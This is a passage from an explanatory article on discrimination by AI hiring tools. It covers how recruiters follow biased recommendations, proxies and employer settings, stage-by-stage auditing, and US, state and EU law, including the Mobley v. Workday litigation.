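Distrusting the tool helped only sometimes. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when the tool followed common stereotypes, recommending only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones. When it did the opposite, their choices shifted by 49% on average. They may have noticed only the familiar kind of bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

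Recruiters will find a moderate bias hard to notice, because any single recommendation can look reasonable. Showing them their tool's selection rates by group seems more useful than a general warning, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Applicants the recruiter never sees

Even a careful recruiter can't correct a rejection without reading the application. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of women who are equally qualified, and the recruiter reads only the recommended applications. If the recruiter advances half of the recommended men and half of the recommended women, the final rates are 25% and 20%, and the impact ratio is still 0.8. The recruiter could equalise the rates by advancing a larger share of the recommended women, but the women the tool wrongly rejected would still be rejected.

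The British regulator's evidence suggested that managers rarely looked at low-scoring applicants. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, found similar habits in interviews with 23 people in Australia, 18 of them recruiters. One interviewee described hiring managers who would see only applicants with a grade average of 95 or more. The software found those applicants, and "they're the only people then that we'd look at". Sheard notes that grades are a known proxy for social class.

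An employer can also change who reaches a recruiter without changing the model. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of using the same language models on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. In one, the model judged each résumé in a single step. In the other, an AI agent for the employer and one for the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, the single-step method advanced 33.3% of applications and the two-agent method advanced 39.3%. The two-agent method also rejected some applications that the single-step method had advanced, so it wasn't just more lenient. An audit of one method therefore doesn't cover the other.

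### A recruiter's own proxies

Recruiters used proxies long before they had software, and the evidence goes beyond the experiments with names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites a 2012 study by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their leisure activities. To a recruiter, this can feel like getting on well with someone, but expensive hobbies are more common among people from wealthy families.

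Rivera and András Tilcsik tested the effect of such hobbies in a 2016 experiment with American law firms. They varied the applicant's sex and signs of social class, including hobbies such as sailing, in otherwise similar applications. Signs of an upper-class background greatly helped men but didn't help women.

An auditor who tested a hobby only on women's applications would have missed this effect, and one who averaged over both sexes would have understated it. If sailing raises men's callback rate by 10 points and lowers women's by 2, the average effect is only 4 points. Auditors should test each hobby on applications from both sexes. American employment law doesn't generally protect social class, but an employer that rewards a hobby only in men is treating the sexes differently.

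These preferences can also undo an anonymised first stage. If the employer withholds hobbies from the tool but then shows the recruiter the full résumé, the hobbies can still affect who gets an interview. The employer therefore has to decide what information to give both the recruiter and the model.

### The employer's settings

Someone chooses what the tool should look for before a recruiter sees any score. One of Sheard's interviewees had put "our 50 top-performing graduates" through the model as examples, while another employer used everyone in a particular graduate role. A call centre had its high performers take an assessment, built a profile of the ideal person from their results, and interviewed only applicants who matched it.

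Another interviewee, whose organisation had decided against such tools, described a problem with choosing top performers. If a manager wrongly decides early on that someone lacks talent, that person may get fewer opportunities and so perform worse five years later. The label is then accurate, but the difference in performance began with a biased decision.

Some recruiters asked for applicants who would be a "good fit" or the "ideal person". These are poor targets because they let whoever chose the examples define the job through them. A measurable result, such as resolving customers' problems, would be a better target.

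Filters add proxies that a test of the vendor's model won't find. Sheard points out that LinkedIn's recruiting tool lets users filter by year of graduation, years of experience and seniority, which all suggest age. An auditor who starts with the applications that the model scored will miss everyone such a filter removed.

The employer also chooses the cutoff. Because a higher cutoff can lower the impact ratio, the employer should record the reason for its choice and recalculate the selection rates whenever the cutoff changes.

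The choice of vendor can also disadvantage a group. Sheard reports figures that HireVue published in 2022 for the software that transcribes its video interviews. The software got less than 10% of words wrong on average for English speakers in the United States, but 12% to 22% for non-native speakers with accents, depending on their country of origin, with the highest rate for people from China. A recruiter who reads only the transcript may mistake these errors for a confused answer. Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their vendors about accents, and the vendors reassured them. One vendor said its system was "really good at understanding accents" but gave no evidence.

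Sheard's interviews show how employers use these tools but don't measure how often the settings cause discrimination. They still show why the auditor should ask for the employer's configuration as well as the vendor's report, however the courts divide responsibility between employer and vendor.

### When human review helps

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites 2023 Pew Research Center findings that most Americans oppose letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire. Roughly two in three wouldn't want to apply for a job if AI played any part in that decision. There are good reasons to want a person involved, since a person can consider unusual circumstances and answer for the decision. But a reviewer won't necessarily remove the tool's bias.

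The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from a Danish recruitment platform. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists. More deliberation was linked to fairer results, though this could partly reflect differences between the jobs or recruiters. However, recruiters who search a database themselves aren't in the same position as those who receive a ranked list and a reason to trust it.

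*Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which the gender gap in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller with a simple language model than with recruiters who screened CVs by hand.

These findings don't contradict each other if the result depends on whose bias is larger. Suppose a recruiter follows the tool in a share f of cases and decides independently in the rest. Then, roughly,

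final gap = f × (tool's gap) + (1 − f) × (recruiter's own gap)

If the tool has a gap of 20 points and the recruiter has none, the final gap is about 16 points when the recruiter follows the tool 81% of the time (f = 0.81), and 10 points when the recruiter follows it half the time. But if the tool has no gap and the recruiter has one of 20 points, the final gap grows as the recruiter follows the tool less often.

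The formula doesn't account for recruiters who specifically notice and correct biased recommendations, and who would therefore do better than it predicts. There is little evidence that recruiters do this reliably. Brookings argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short for this reason, and the experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports that view, at least when reviewers have little time and candidates look equally good. An employer shouldn't count human review as a safeguard until it has measured what its own reviewers change.

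### Record every stage

To check how recruiters use the score, the employer needs a log of each application's score and recommendation, the filters and cutoff in force, whether a recruiter opened the file, what the recruiter could see, and the decision. The log also needs the time of each step, because a recruiter who rejects 40 people in a minute hasn't reviewed their applications.

The auditor can then calculate the selection rate at each stage. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of applicants from the previous stage who got through.

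| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the filters | 800 (80%) | 720 (72%) | 0.90 |
| Scored above the cutoff | 400 (50%) | 324 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Invited by the recruiter | 100 (25%) | 73 (23%) | 0.90 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.73 and fails. The vendor and the recruiter could each truthfully report a ratio of 0.90.

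Equal invitation rates for men and women at a late stage don't prove that the recruiter is fair. If women need stronger qualifications to pass the tool's screening, the women who reach the recruiter will be better qualified on average than the men, and a fair recruiter should invite a larger share of them. The auditor should therefore compare men and women with similar job-related qualifications at that stage.

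### Hide the score at random

A log can't show whether a recruiter agreed with the score or just followed it. To find out, the employer can hide the scores for a random selection of vacancies. This is better than hiding only some scores within one vacancy's applicant pool, because a recruiter might treat a missing score as a bad sign.

Suppose recruiters advance 30% of men and 27% of women when the scores are hidden, and 32% and 22% when they are visible. The gap grows from 3 percentage points to 10, so showing the scores adds 7 points. The other 3 points may come from the recruiters' own proxies or from differences in qualifications. With 1,000 applications in each of the four groups, the 7-point increase is about 2.5 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 in each, it is only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The employer needs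 more applications if outcomes within a vacancy are related.

In the hidden condition, recruiters have to see applicants from the whole range of scores, or the tool will still have chosen whom they consider. If there are too many applications to read, the employer can mix a random sample of low-scoring ones into the pile without marking them. The applicants in that sample should get a real chance of an interview. If recruiters advance 15 of 100 low-scoring women but 5 of 100 low-scoring men, the tool is probably stricter with women than the recruiters are.

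The employer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by giving them invented applications with some deliberately wrong recommendations, including one where the tool prefers a clearly weaker candidate. The experiment with equally qualified candidates did not test that case. The applications are invented because it would be unfair to run this test on real applicants.

The comparison should continue after the interview. *Better Together* (2025) did this in two experiments on AI-assisted recruitment. Finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. That suggests the AI interviews added useful information, but a pass is still an interviewer's opinion. An employer that can follow its hires should also compare how well they do the job.

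## Know what the law asks the audit to show

The log that shows how recruiters use a score can also become evidence in a lawsuit. A court will usually ask what caused a disparity, whether the job justifies it and whether anyone intended it. An audit needs different evidence for each of these questions. A court is unlikely to ask whether the model contains a proxy.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

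In the United States, a disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out these steps before criticising how regulators apply them.

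| Legal question | Useful evidence | Evidence that often falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular practice cause a disparity? | Selection rates for the position and stage, with a paired test or a rerun without the feature | A vendor's pooled figures |
| Is the practice job-related? | A link between the feature and later job performance | A correlation with managers' opinions |
| Would an alternative work as well? | A repaired model, tested on new applicants at the same cutoff | Accuracy measured against a biased label |
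| Did anyone intend to use the attribute? | Emails, design notes and reasons for settings | The model's own explanations |

An employer can't defend a discriminatory stage of selection by pointing to a fair final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion to supervisor, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates didn't protect the exam from challenge, because the Black candidates who failed it had already lost their chance at promotion.

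Plaintiffs normally have to identify the part of the process that caused the disparity. If the parts can't be separated for analysis, Title VII treats the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of weak predictors, because the disparity couldn't be traced to any single one.

The outcome of the third step may depend on the label. In the example with the certificate and the club, the best repair shrank the gap but made the model worse at predicting managers' ratings. Whether the repaired model is an "equally effective" alternative depends on whether the court measures success by those ratings or by skill.

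### When using a proxy counts as intentional

An employer that filters out certain postcodes to avoid Black applicants discriminates intentionally, even if it never uses race. The question is harder when an employer uses a correlated feature for another reason. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights would have become permanent. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service isn't in itself age discrimination, even though older workers tend to have more of them. An employer would be discriminating by age if it used pension status as a stand-in for age.

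By that reasoning, a proxy that a model picks up in training is usually not intentional discrimination by the employer. The employer's position is harder to defend if it learns of the proxy from an audit and keeps it. American law distinguishes knowing that a rule will hurt a group from intending that harm, but a court could treat the knowledge as evidence of intent, especially if the employer has no other reason to keep the feature.

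Repairs carry a legal risk too. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which appears to rule out the separate cutoffs for men and women described earlier. The law is less clear about a model that uses the attribute only in training and then sets it to the same value for everyone.

It is legally safer to repair a model before it scores real applicants than to discard its ranking afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' exam after seeing that white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination. To justify its decision, the city would have needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to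 design it fairly for everyone.

The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter, and considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Deleting club membership because it has nothing to do with the job is easier to defend than deleting it to reach a ratio of 0.8, and the employer should record its reason when it makes the change.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

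In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability "creates a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups have different outcomes.

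The Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026. Its opinion doesn't declare the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII void. It concludes that the EEOC's reading of them is unconstitutional, and that they should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would change all three steps:

- Plaintiffs would have to allege facts showing causation at the start of the case, and prove it later.
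- Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- A plaintiff's alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and the employer would win if this was reasonably debatable.

The opinion lists practices that it presumes are job-related, including aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements. The last is striking because a high school diploma was one of the requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*.

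The opinion doesn't discuss algorithms, but most hiring models would easily meet its standard. The irrelevant club predicts managers' ratings, so an employer could call it helpful. A chance correlation with lacrosse might still count as arbitrary if the plaintiff could show it was a coincidence.

On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). The proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, is part of the same effort.

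The commission also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their staff by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Some models are trained with current staff as positive examples, and these reports show whether those staff come mostly from one group. An auditor couldn't calculate selection rates from the reports, because they don't cover rejected applicants.

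### What plaintiffs and states can still do

The opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, judges can reject the government's reading, and states can enforce their own laws. But an applicant without the EEOC's help has to pay for experts and fight for records that the agency could have demanded.

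The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the federal age law in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but that law gives employers an easier defence. An employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but doesn't have to prove business necessity.

### Should a gap without intent bring liability?

Opponents of such liability point out that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that if each one could lead to a lawsuit, employers would protect themselves by hiring to racial quotas, which is itself discrimination. The Supreme Court has shared this concern, and in a 2015 housing case it required safeguards such as proof of causation.

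Supporters reply that a gap alone has never been enough for liability, because an employer can justify its practice. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the threat of a lawsuit has made employers adopt more thoughtful and rigorous standards for selection criteria. Rejected applicants can also rarely get evidence of what an employer was thinking.

The quota argument is strongest when justifying a practice is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" requirements in the 1978 guidelines for documenting a study that shows a test predicts performance. A small employer may never make enough hires to run such a study, and could reasonably decide that equalising its hiring numbers across groups is cheaper.

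But when applied to learned models, the Office of Legal Counsel's own standard would miss most of the proxies described so far, because it tests for hidden intent and accepts any plausible link to the job. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the workers won even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office responds that the company had segregated jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was a serious risk that it intended to discriminate. In 1991, however, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and put the burden of justification on employers.

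A better compromise would be to keep liability for unintentional discrimination but accept simpler evidence of job relevance from small employers. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers has enough data to do a proper study.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software is still far from a verdict, and no court has found that the software discriminated. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports his claim that his more than 100 applications to companies using Workday's AI tools were all rejected. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

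The plaintiffs now allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. Workday disputes this, denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

An early question was whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions. In her July 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but allowed other claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Under that distinction, the employer is responsible for a knockout question about the right to work, but the vendor may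 also be responsible for a learned score.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, because Mobley had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's case history.

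On June 22, 2026, a judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge also let one plaintiff proceed with the allegation that such tools can infer illness from signs like medical leave. The plaintiff still has to prove this allegation.

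Evidence has been hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling that let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret. The data was protected because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, and mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet" didn't waive that protection. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but ordered the company to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

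An employer should be wary when a vendor says it tests for bias but won't show the results. The employer also has to decide what its own audit is for, because if it keeps the audit confidential as legal advice, the audit will do little to persuade a court or the public that its tool is fair.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the case involves three different features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data and gave no opinion on causation.

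Workday also says that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This is a fair reason to doubt that the AI caused any particular rejection. But it is weak evidence on whether the AI raised the rejection rate, because people who got the job have little reason to join such a lawsuit. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare selection rates among all applicants, by age, with the features on and off.

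On March 9, 2027, Judge Lin will hear both motions on whether applicants can sue together. If they can't, many will probably drop their claims, because a claim over a single rejection is rarely worth the cost of analysing an algorithm.

### State rules that name proxies

Illinois has the most specific rule. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, and from using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The Act doesn't ban ZIP codes outright, so a court may have to decide what counts as using one as a proxy. An employer that needs staff nearby could avoid much of the problem by asking applicants whether they can get to work on time.

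California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected basis, so Mandarin could be a proxy in both of the earlier stories. An employer is liable if it uses a proxy in a way that discriminates, not merely because the correlation exists, and it can still defend a job-related practice. The regulations treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence, including how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. They also require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years. Under the regulations, tools that measure reaction time may disadvantage people with certain disabilities, which is a particular concern for assessment games.

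Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. It required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, covering both unequal treatment and unequal impact, without singling out proxies. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026 so they could consider changes, and an employer there needs to check the current text before relying on the original duties. A federal executive order of December 2025 criticised the law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it can't repeal a state statute.

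In *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Mills (2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there can't escape liability by saying that the software made the choice.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

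The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, look for proxies or check job relevance. The law also sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might violate other laws.

For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap at a stricter cutoff that an employer may use. In some circumstances, an employer may rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers, which has the same drawback as other pooled figures.

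Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published an audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

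Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but a penalty deters little if violations go undetected. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters more in European law. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. It generally can't justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as genuine job requirements and wider ones for age. Lack of intent isn't a defence to either.

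Most lawyers treat algorithmic proxies as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue that some are direct discrimination. Older cases about human decisions support this view. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council meant to help pensioners, because pension age itself depended on sex.

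For direct discrimination, an attribute found only in one group doesn't have to be shared by everyone in that group. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although most women aren't pregnant at any given time. The same logic could cover a model that marks down graduates of a women's college. It would be harder to apply to speaking Mandarin or living in a particular postcode, because people from every group can do either. It would be harder still to apply to a learned combination of many weak clues, which may predict sex accurately without being inseparable from it.

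An audit for a European employer should report whether only one group can have a feature, as well as how strongly the feature correlates with group membership. If only women can have the feature, using it may be unlawful even with evidence that it predicts performance.

Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information may count against it in court. An employer that can't explain its model may have trouble proving that it didn't discriminate.

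### The AI Act's duties for hiring tools

The EU's AI Act classifies software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such tools must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which helps when applicants' groups are unknown. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used.

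The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, and complying with it doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim. But the documents and logs it requires could give a court much of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so employers should confirm the current date. The rules on direct and indirect discrimination already apply to hiring software, regardless of that timetable.
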